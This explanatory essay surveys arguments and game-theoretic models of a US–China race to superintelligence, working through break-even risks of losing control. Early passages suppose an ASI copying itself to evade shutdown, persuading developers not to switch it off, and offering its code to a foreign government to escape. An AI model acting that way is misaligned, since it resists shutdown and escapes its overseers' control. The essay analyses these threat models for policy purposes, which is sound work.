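The same two philosophers make the case to scholars of international relations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Those scholars know well that a state that races may lose to its rival or provoke a war. The paper adds the danger that AI itself ends up in charge, and calls any analysis that leaves it out "drastically incomplete".

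They point out that an ASI wouldn't have to be hostile to harm people. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants. An ASI might likewise use resources that people need. Its developers couldn't count on switching it off, since it might have copied itself elsewhere or talked them out of it. It might even offer its source code to a foreign government, promising world domination. A state that felt it was losing the race would have an obvious reason to accept, so a race meant to protect the builder could help its system escape.

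People would have to stop such a system before it became superintelligent. If the system anticipated this, people and the system might each have reason to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues also worry that governments that succeeded in aligning one system would grow complacent, as they believe states have grown complacent about nuclear weapons because deterrence hasn't failed so far.

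They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Bengio cites a survey in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely a particular state is to keep control of its first ASI, but both show that many researchers consider the danger more than negligible.

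Aschenbrenner answers that the United States should win a healthy lead and use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the US government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A government that used its lead only to go faster would be no safer for being ahead.

They want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries. They doubt that China is racing now, and want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums and sharing any solution to alignment. They are more cautious about a worldwide moratorium, because states might not accept the monitoring it would require, and better algorithms would probably let people build ASI on ordinary hardware eventually.

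Their precedent for sharing comes from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They argue, correctly, that no state benefits if its rival loses control. But a state might fear a rival that keeps control just as much, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example. Information about locks didn't give the Soviet Union more warheads, but a method for controlling ASI could be the one thing China still lacked. Sharing makes most sense for a government that thinks losing control would be worse than Chinese dominance.

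Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if fears of it are probably unfounded, and Bengio urges caution even if catastrophe is unlikely. A small risk is enough to justify more safety research, which is a small sacrifice compared with the possible loss. Giving up a race that a rival might win is a much larger sacrifice, so only a larger risk would justify it. Bengio's proposal would reduce that sacrifice. He wants a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries to develop AGI under multilateral governance, with technology to verify that states keep their agreements, so that no state would have to trust its rival.

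### Hard to control, or impossible?

A defender of racing can accept these difficulties and reply that they show only that control is hard. One of Tegmark's readers argued that only one attempt at control has to work, however many fail, just as developers need only one successful way to build AGI. Tegmark answered that the reader's plan had no proofs or numerical limits on the risk. Regulators require such limits for much less dangerous technology. He says they won't approve a nuclear reactor unless the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year.

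Tegmark's answer concerns who bears the burden of proof. A regulator can refuse to approve a reactor until the company shows that the reactor is safe, because a delay does relatively little harm. A government that fears a rival may suffer serious harm by waiting, so it can't treat missing proof of safety as proof of danger. It still has to estimate the odds, and Tegmark can offer only his own judgment of them.

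The reader's comparison is also flawed because a developer whose first AGI design fails can try another, but may not get a second chance if a method for controlling a superintelligence fails. Even if a good method exists, developers have to tell it apart from the bad ones before they use it.

Another reader noted that some developers expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory and study it before deciding what to do with it. Warnings may not discourage them, because the more dangerous they think AGI is, the more they may want one to study before a rival has one. To persuade them, a critic has to show that the system could escape while they were studying it, which is easier to believe of a superintelligence than of the first AGI.

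The reply has little force against Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Rendall, who never claim that control will fail. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Her conclusion counts against both the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares and Trump's "hoax" claim.

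### Could controllable tools bring the same advantage?

A state might not need to risk building AGI if it could get the same advantages from systems that stayed under control. Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI" as fast as they can, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thinks tool AI could deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cleaner energy, and that AGI would add little for now.

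Tegmark's definition makes tool AI controllable by assumption. Several readers objected that it leaves open which systems would qualify. A program that predicts protein shapes is easy to control because it does only one thing. A general assistant that writes software and carries out long tasks is much closer to an AGI, and companies and armies have strong reasons to want it. One reader worried that someone could use even a harmless assistant to design an uncontrollable system. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants.

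Whether tools would be enough for a state worried about its rival is a harder question. New medicines don't protect a country from an ASI that can find its submarines. If tools can't match what an ASI could do, a state that relies on them is safe only as long as nobody builds and controls an ASI. But if a controllable tool could disarm a nuclear power, the race to build it would be an ordinary arms race, and the argument about losing control would not apply. Tegmark assumes that tools could not disarm a nuclear power. In his reply to a reader, he expected the United States and China to keep building more powerful tools while nuclear deterrence still held between them.

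## The claim that racing defeats itself whatever the exact risk

The critics discussed so far all rely on some estimate of the risk, even if only that it is substantial. Katzke and Futerman claim to need no such estimate. They write, "We do not take a position on the likelihood of loss of control," but still conclude that a race to ASI endangers the states that take part.

Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion by accepting their opponents' assumptions and trying to show that those assumptions count against racing. The main assumption is that ASI would be decisive. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races*, a post Mateusz wrote at Convergence Analysis, the research organization where Katzke also worked, describes it as the belief that whoever first acquires powerful enough AI could become "the primary arbiter of the future". Katzke and Futerman don't ask whether this is true. They think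 racing to ASI is extremely dangerous if it is, and unnecessary if it isn't.

### From a decisive advantage to a loss of control

The argument starts from the premise that a state has to be first only if ASI would give the winner a decisive military advantage.

But a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its builder's. The more decisive an advantage racers expect ASI to give them, the worse they must expect a loss of control to be.

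A decisive ASI would also be harder to control. It would have to overcome more than today's armies, because by then rivals would have advanced AI of their own and might join forces. Katzke and Futerman think a system is most likely to get that far ahead if AI improves extremely fast around the level of superintelligence, which could happen if AI systems automated AI research or if one system kept improving itself. Developers would then have very little time to notice that a control method had stopped working and find a better one. Katzke and Futerman add in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) that small differences between a system's goals and its developers' could grow large as the system became more capable.

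Competition would leave even less time. A state that feared losing would move researchers and computers from work on control to work on capability, and might choose a faster but more dangerous way to build the system. Military secrecy would also shut out many researchers who could have helped.

Racers therefore can't assume slow progress when they estimate the chance of control but a sudden leap when they estimate the military advantage. If AI improves slowly, developers may have time to test and correct each system, but rivals will probably keep up. If it improves suddenly, the winner may dominate, but its developers will have had little time to prepare. Aschenbrenner is consistent, since he expects rapid acceleration and warns that control could fail during it.

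Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers that would remain even if control were certain, war and the concentration of power at home. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack American data centers and chip plants before the project succeeded. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge of the ASI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

### How the estimate comes back

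Katzke and Futerman say that we don't need to be certain that ASI would be hard to control to see that racing is dangerous. This is true, but a state may still accept a danger to avoid a worse or more likely one. To decide whether it should, it needs to know roughly how large the danger is.

The argument shows that an uncontrolled ASI could destroy the state that built it, but not that it would. Developers can lose control of a system that has not yet done any harm. A government might fear such a system as much as it would fear a rival with the same power, but the expected damage also depends on what the system does.

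The argument about speed shows only that developers are more likely to lose control if progress is fast than if it is slow. Fast progress might raise the risk from 1% to 3%, or from 20% to 60%. The risk triples in both cases, but a government might accept 3% and refuse 60%. Developers might also get more control work done in a short time than the argument implies, because the AI systems that speed up progress could do some of it, as Aschenbrenner proposes. People would still have to judge that work, though, and they would be no faster than before.

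Katzke and Futerman do seem to take a position at one point, when they sum up their discussion of control and write that the assumption behind the race implies that the probability of losing control "is high". In the 2025 article, they say the pace of a race would make reliable control methods "nearly impossible" to develop. These are estimates of the chance of keeping control, though without numbers, and they go beyond what the argument has shown. A reader who accepts them has a strong reason not to race, but has also accepted something close to Tegmark's forecast.

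Their own example of a 10% risk against a 20% risk, in which the United States builds ASI anyway, also shows that the size of the risk matters. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar prediction from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Because racing also risks war and the concentration of power, the case against it depends less on the chance of keeping AGI under control. Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers as successive barriers that make winning "nearly impossible". If a state had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, it would get past all three only about half the time, so its odds of winning could be poor even if its chance of keeping control were fairly high. But for the overall chance to be as low as 5%, the chance of getting past each barrier would have to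 be about 37%, if all three were equal. A state can't tell which case it is in without estimating all three chances, including the chance of control.

### Could a decisive lead build up slowly?

A state might also gain a decisive advantage gradually, if its AI improved a little faster than its rivals' every year until they could no longer catch up. Its developers would have years to test their control methods. This would be the most favorable case for racing, because the state could win without the extreme time pressure that makes control difficult.

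Katzke and Futerman discuss this possibility in a footnote and consider it less likely than a leap. They argue that the losing states would see the result coming and could attack the leader's project or steal from it. They also expect gradual gains to spread across borders, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe into how electricity and other general-purpose technologies affect military power. They take this research to suggest that a state can stay competitive without the most advanced technology.

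Whether theft would keep rivals level depends on how well the leader protects its work. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union, and that a project's staff can make mistakes, take bribes or give in to extortion. In response to this kind of argument, a reader of *The Three Filters*, a post about plans for surviving ASI, wrote that the Soviet Union needed years to steal atomic secrets. The reader expects a laboratory close to ASI to use AI throughout its security, which might stop even governments from stealing its model weights. If so, stealing from the leader would become harder as its AI improved.

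Rivals might also be less willing to attack than the footnote suggests. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless there is concrete evidence for it. They think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which better AI rapidly builds still better AI. A lead that grew slowly would give rivals more time to attack but might never alarm them enough to do it.

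The whole argument assumes well-informed states, since a state that didn't understand ASI would have no reason to race for it. This makes the footnote defensible as part of an internal critique. But a government deciding whether to race has to predict what its actual rival will do, and the rival may be neither well informed nor willing to risk a nuclear war.

The footnote also fits poorly with the argument about war. Katzke and Futerman think China would probably notice that the United States was close to ASI, because the project would need huge data centers and a lot of electricity, and China could watch what researchers were doing. With this much warning, China could also intervene before a sudden leap, so the threat of intervention doesn't clearly make a slow lead less likely than a leap. A leap would still leave China less time to respond. Another comment on *The Three Filters* describes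 a case in which China might have no time at all. If progress depends more on new insights than on computing power, a laboratory could gain a decisive lead before other governments suspected that it was close.

Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety could also fail if rivals are willing to attack, because a state that is clearly ahead gives its rival a reason to strike. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the rival might hold off if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, but this would require a race so close that neither side could pause without falling behind. The plan therefore works only if the leader can stay well ahead without provoking an attack, for example because the rival doesn't realize what is happening or because the threat of nuclear retaliation deters it.

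### What a state wants from ASI

Katzke and Futerman assume that states behave as defensive realism predicts. According to this theory of international relations, states put their survival and security first and act mainly to prevent threats to them. Katzke and Futerman attribute this outlook to advocates of racing, who say that the United States must beat China to protect itself, not to expand its power.

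For such a state, human extinction and being at a rival's mercy are both worst-case outcomes. Nathan Sears argues that a threat to humanity is also a threat to national survival, because no nation can outlive humanity, and that states' failure to eliminate such threats is a problem for realism. Katzke and Futerman agree that extinction threatens every state, but reply that a state may accept that danger if removing it would expose the state to a more likely one.

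They also rely on defensive realism to say that a "non-negligible" risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer that neither develop ASI. This part of their argument comes closest to needing no estimate of the risk. If a state wants only security and is sure its rival will hold back, it gains nothing by building ASI, so even a 1% risk would be a reason not to build. The state would not need to know whether the true figure was 1% or 50%.

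A state that prizes dominance gives something up when it holds back, so the risk must be higher before it prefers restraint. The 10% threshold for a mutual pause in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is above zero because winning has some value in that model.

Some advocates of racing do seem to want dominance. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's goal of "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the United States' position after the Soviet Union fell. They quote it to show why China would feel threatened, but it also suggests that he wants more from AI than protection. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it will pursue "global AI dominance". Even a state that wants only security may see a benefit in winning. An agreement protects such a state only while both sides keep to it, whereas an ASI under its control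 might remove the threat permanently.

A government might also race mainly to become richer. One reader of the paper thought some policymakers probably imagine AI providing cheap labor and higher productivity without threatening other countries' survival. A system that could do this might not be able to defeat an army, so losing control of it might not endanger the state. Another reader replied that countries also care about how rich they are compared with others. Still, a government with this aim doesn't share the internal critique's starting assumption. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the more common American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China, and they argue only against the race.

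### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if both states mainly want to survive, they face a trust dilemma, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to do so. On this reading, their table of scores gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

A state with these scores needs little trust in its rival to hold back. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports their claim that an agreement could be worth keeping even if inspectors and intelligence agencies were far from perfect at checking compliance.

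The required trust is this low because they score mutual restraint so far above racing. They say their analysis would hold even if states preferred restraint only mildly. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but an agreement would be harder to maintain. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival, and if it were worth 2.2, more than 83%. Below 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. The scores are illustrative and don't come from a probability of losing control. But a state working out its own scores would need to estimate that probability, because the risk of losing control is a large part of what makes racing worse than restraint.

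A reader of the paper raised a different objection: what is best for citizens may not be best for the state itself. The citizens of both countries might prefer mutual restraint, while each government would rather race if the other held back. The governments would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even though their citizens were not. Another reader thought commercial pressure within each country could have the same effect.

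This objection is weak when applied to extinction, since leaders would die along with everyone else, but stronger when applied to the concentration of power. Katzke and Futerman count that concentration as a danger to the United States because it would probably end liberal democracy. The officials or executives in charge of a controlled ASI, however, would themselves gain that power, and they might accept a risk of losing control that most citizens would refuse.

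## How much risk of losing control makes restraint the better choice

The break-even risk is the probability of losing control above which holding back serves a state better than racing. It depends on whether the state's rival races or also holds back. The risk that justifies mutual restraint can be as low as 1%, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. The risk that justifies unilateral restraint is much higher, and in some models no risk is high enough.

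### The two games

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to explain the two games that writers on the AI race have in mind. In the first, an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that doesn't. If both states build, neither can take anything. In the second, both states already have arsenals, and each is deciding whether to fire first. The table gives one state's payoff in each situation.

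| What happens | Building an arsenal | Firing it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state does it | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state does it | 1 | −2 |
| Both states do it | −1 | −4 |
| Only the rival does it | −2 | −5 |

Two states deciding whether to build AGI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival doesn't build, a state gets 1 by building and 0 by not building. If the rival does build, the state gets −1 by building and −2 by not building. Each state therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −1, although each would get 0 if neither built.

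Deciding whether to fire is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. A state does better to hold fire if its rival would too, because attacking would provoke retaliation and leave it with a loss of 2. If the rival is going to attack anyway, firing destroys some of the rival's missiles and reduces the state's loss from 5 to 4.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one stable outcome, in which both states build. The trust dilemma has two, peace and war, and both states prefer peace. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma can last only if penalties or rewards change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, each state needs only good reason to believe that the other will comply. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which is about competition between AI companies, adds that anything that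 solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma.

### The break-even formula

The post replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that there is "no pause button". Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can threaten to use them if attacked. He thinks AGI is different because building it and using it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds a system and keeps control of it, the other side has no time to build one in response. He concludes that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

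The post tests this claim with a simple model. A state gains *W* if it wins the race and keeps control of its ASI. It loses *D* if the winner loses control, whichever state that is, and *L* if its rival's controlled ASI dominates it. The winner has a probability *r* of losing control. If both states race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither builds an ASI, nothing changes.

| What happens | Average payoff for a state |
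|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 |
| Only this state builds | (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* |
| Both race | (1 − *r*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *rD* |
| Only the rival builds | −(1 − *r*)*L* − *rD* |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 0 by holding back too, so it should build only if (1 − *r*)*W* is more than *rD*. The two are equal when *r* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), the break-even risk for mutual restraint. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the break-even risk is 50%, which is where Ash's figure comes from. It falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

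With *W* and *L* at 10 and *D* at 90, the payoffs on either side of the 10% break-even risk are:

| What happens | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains 5 units of payoff by building AGI while its rival holds back. It would lose 10 units by doing so at a 20% risk, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

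The harm from losing the race, *L*, doesn't appear in the formula. The formula compares building alone with neither state building, and in both cases the rival has no ASI, so the state can't lose to it. So a government's fear of Chinese dominance, however strong, can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

But *L* does affect how much a state has to trust its rival. At a 20% risk, a state that holds back while its rival races gets −26, which is 8 worse than if it had raced too. A state that races while its rival holds back gets −10, which is 10 worse than if it had also held back. Holding back is therefore better if the state thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If *L* were 30 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 62%. Ash's fear of losing doesn't rule out an agreement, but it means the agreement needs better verification.

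How much a state must trust its rival also depends on the risk of losing control. With the original payoffs, a state would need to be 90% sure that its rival will hold back if the risk is 11%, barely past the break-even point, but only 11% sure if the risk is 50%. An agreement is therefore fragile if both governments think the risk is only slightly above break-even.

A state that is certain its rival will race should race too if the risk of losing control is below 100%, because the expected harm from catastrophe, *rD*, is the same whether or not it races.

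This result would change if a second racer made the race more dangerous. In the 20% example, a state that holds back while its rival races gets −26. If it also races, its average payoff is −90 times the risk of losing control, since the potential gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out. Holding back would be better if joining the race raised that risk from 20% to more than about 29%.

The post's author thinks many of the people who matter already see enough risk for an agreement to make sense. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and the author calls it conservative to assume doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. But neither man can commit the United States to an agreement, and President Trump, who can, dismisses the danger.

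### When a state that holds back can still win

In that model, a state that holds back never builds ASI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives such a state some chance of building ASI first, and finds that even unilateral restraint can then be in a state's interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its co-authors include Leonard Dung, one of the philosophers who argued against racing, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

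Each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe if it wins, or races, which carries a 15% risk. The authors choose 15% after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% but estimates for a wider range of disasters are higher. Their model has four other variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
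- The winner's advantage, *w*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *w*, so a loser gets nothing if the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, and can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how strongly a lead or a faster pace affects the odds of winning.

If *s* is a state's chance of avoiding catastrophe should it win, and *t* is its rival's, the state's average payoff is:

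P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*t*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

A state has an *s* of 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e* raised to the power (1 − *s*)/*σ*. With *σ* at 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the states are equally capable, the racing state beats the paused one 82% of the time.

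Suppose two equal states are in a race where the winner takes all. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If one breaks the pause, its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 percentage points to 69.5%, because it wins 82% of the time and keeps control in 85% of those cases. But the chance of catastrophe also rises, from zero to 12.3%. Breaking the pause is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

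Pausing is a much bigger sacrifice if the rival is racing. When both race, each state has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, because the rival still usually wins. Pausing therefore lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

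Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. In this example, with two equal states, a cost below 1.6 leads to Preemption, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses without needing assurance that the other will.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader would still win 62% of the time if it paused while the other state raced, so it does better to pause whatever the other state does. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which it considers worth the extra danger. The leader's caution may therefore encourage its rival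 to take risks.

A 2026 post titled *pause from behind losing heroically* argues instead that, under certain conditions, the laggard does best to stop and show credibly that it has stopped. In the post's model, pausing lowers the risk of an AI takeover. This could make sense if the leader would slow down once nobody was chasing it. The post acknowledges that the model may contain a miscalculation or leave out a condition.

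### Does a higher risk favor restraint?

Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of catastrophe at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause, not how likely it must be, which is what a control estimate measures. Their formulas allow other risks, but a higher risk also makes racing faster. A state that accepts a 30% risk beats a paused rival 95% of the time, compared with 62% for a state that accepts a 5% risk.

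The table shows the odd effect this has on unilateral restraint. It uses their formulas for equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with *σ* = 0.1. In the last column, the speed of racing is constant, so only the risk changes.

| Risk if a state races | Cost above which mutual restraint is stable | Cost above which unilateral restraint is better | The same, if racing always wins 82% of the time against a paused rival |
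|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 3.1 |

Under the original formulas, a more dangerous race is also a faster one. It makes mutual restraint easier but unilateral restraint harder, because a state that pauses alone has little chance against a fast rival. If speed is held constant, a higher risk favors both kinds of restraint. The last column applies to anyone who raises their risk estimate because control looks harder than they thought, since that discovery doesn't make anyone's project faster.

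The paper also concludes that uncertainty about whether ASI is possible makes a pause more attractive. But its model doesn't include that uncertainty, because the chances of winning and losing always add up to 100%, so one of the two states always builds ASI. Instead, *σ* measures how much luck decides the race. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds in the main example, from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 2.2, because a state gains less by hurrying when luck matters more.

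The thresholds also fall if the winner's advantage is smaller. If the loser still got 30% of the value of a safe win, for example from medicines the winner shared, the thresholds would be about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues admit that the scope for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They expect it to grow because governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. It also doesn't show whether people think a catastrophe would be worse than they had assumed or more likely, and their main analysis varies only how bad it would be.

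### RAND's model of faster and slower development

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race to AGI, rather than ASI, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. The model assumes that one of the two will build AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of *A*. The other receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later.

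If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, less than one half, of reaching AGI first. Acceleration by either country causes a harm *c* to both, which includes misuse and conflict between great powers as well as loss of control.

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the country, but accelerating also brings a loss of *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a trust dilemma, which the authors call a coordination game, if the loss is larger. The paper's title therefore describes only one of its two results.

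Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone adds 0.3 × 60, or 18, to what a country gets, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 10, a country gets 70 when both keep to the baseline and 78 when it accelerates alone, so an agreement would not hold. If *c* is 25, it gets only 63 by accelerating alone, so the agreement is stable.

The model has no separate probability of losing control, but a reader can add one. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 360 and loss of control were the only danger, a 5% risk would make *c* equal to 18, the break-even point. If war and misuse accounted for 10 of the 18, loss of control would need to contribute only 8, and the break-even risk would fall to about 2%. A government that worries about the other dangers of a race should therefore prefer an agreement at a lower risk of losing control.

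As in the philosophy teacher's model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too. Both countries bear *c* in full as soon as either accelerates, so a country that keeps to the baseline avoids none of it.

### If the race takes many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue for an unknown number of rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI, and the countries then receive an interim return from their less advanced AI. Let *g* be the return when both keep to the baseline, and *h* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country chooses one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when:

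[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *g* − *h*

If AGI is likely to be a long way off, the returns earned before it arrives matter most. This makes restraint easier if careful development is more profitable, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. But if faster development earns more, a distant AGI makes restraint harder, and a country may accelerate even though *c* is large enough to make a single-round agreement stable.

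Countries can do better by responding to each other. Under the strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. With *d* as the interim return when both accelerate, cooperation lasts if:

*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*g* − *d*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*h* − *d*)

The example with *c* at 10 was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. In the repeated version, we assume interim returns of 5 if both keep to the baseline, 4 if both accelerate and 7 for accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.5, so the threat is enough to keep both countries careful. A cheater would have a head start for only one round, then lose more in the race that followed than it had gained. If the chance is 90%, the left side falls to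 about 10 and the right side rises to 16.5, so the threat is no longer enough, because the cheater will probably have AGI before its rival can respond.

The length of a round therefore matters a great deal. A round lasts roughly as long as a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months of secret work could settle the race, which in effect leaves one decisive round. If inspections caught cheating within weeks, the same race would have many rounds, and retaliation would be a more useful threat. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues more generally that the threat of retaliation can make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt.

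Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. His model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

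A risk that seems tolerable in any one year may not be tolerable over a whole race. A 3% risk each year, for instance, comes to about 26% over ten years. A government that decides one year at a time may never face a risk above its break-even point, even though the risk over the whole race is well above it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with a similar effect. In each round, a player earns more by developing unsafely, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so the round payoffs alone create no dilemma. Over the full race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that would cost them everything. Safe development is therefore better for both if the total risk of disaster is above about 13%, but each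 player is still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

### Why the models disagree about acting alone

In all three models with explicit payoffs for a two-state race, mutual restraint can be stable without either state becoming less selfish, provided the danger is large enough, and the necessary danger is smaller if winning is worth less. The models differ on whether a state should ever hold back while its rival races.

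| Model | Mutual restraint is stable if | Unilateral restraint is better if | If both states hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | The risk is above *W*/(*W* + *D*) | Never, unless catastrophe is certain | Nobody builds ASI |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states at 15% risk | The cost is above 1.6 safe wins | The cost is above 8.9 safe wins | One state builds ASI safely |
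| Abraham and colleagues, single round | *c* is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) | Never | One country builds AGI without paying *c* |

The first two models are more similar than they seem. Suppose again that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that being dominated is as bad as winning is good. Catastrophe is then 8*W* worse than being dominated, while winning is 2*W* better. Roussel and colleagues measure payoffs relative to a safe loss in a winner-takes-all race, so these values correspond to a cost of 4 in their model. If a racing state beats a paused one 82% of the time, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of losing control reaches 8%, and unilateral restraint becomes better at 26%. If the racing state is certain to win, these thresholds are 10% and 100%, as in the philosophy teacher's model.

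So the chance that a careful state still wins makes little difference to the case for an agreement, but it determines whether unilateral restraint can ever be justified. In these models, critics who want the United States to hold back alone therefore need to show both that the risk is high and that holding back would reduce it, either because a careful American project might still finish first or because the rival would slow down too.

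Restraint also means different things in different models. In the philosophy teacher's model, it means that nobody builds ASI. Roussel and colleagues use the word "moratorium", but the states in their model only go more slowly and carefully, and one state always ends up with a safe system. Their model can't show that a permanent ban would be in either state's interest, because every outcome in it includes ASI.

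Careful development may not be completely safe. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7% even under a strong international agreement. If pausing carried that risk in the main example from Roussel and colleagues, and racing still won 82% of the time, mutual restraint would be stable only if catastrophe were at least about 3.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times. A government deciding whether to join an agreement therefore needs to know both how dangerous the race is and how much the agreement would reduce that danger.

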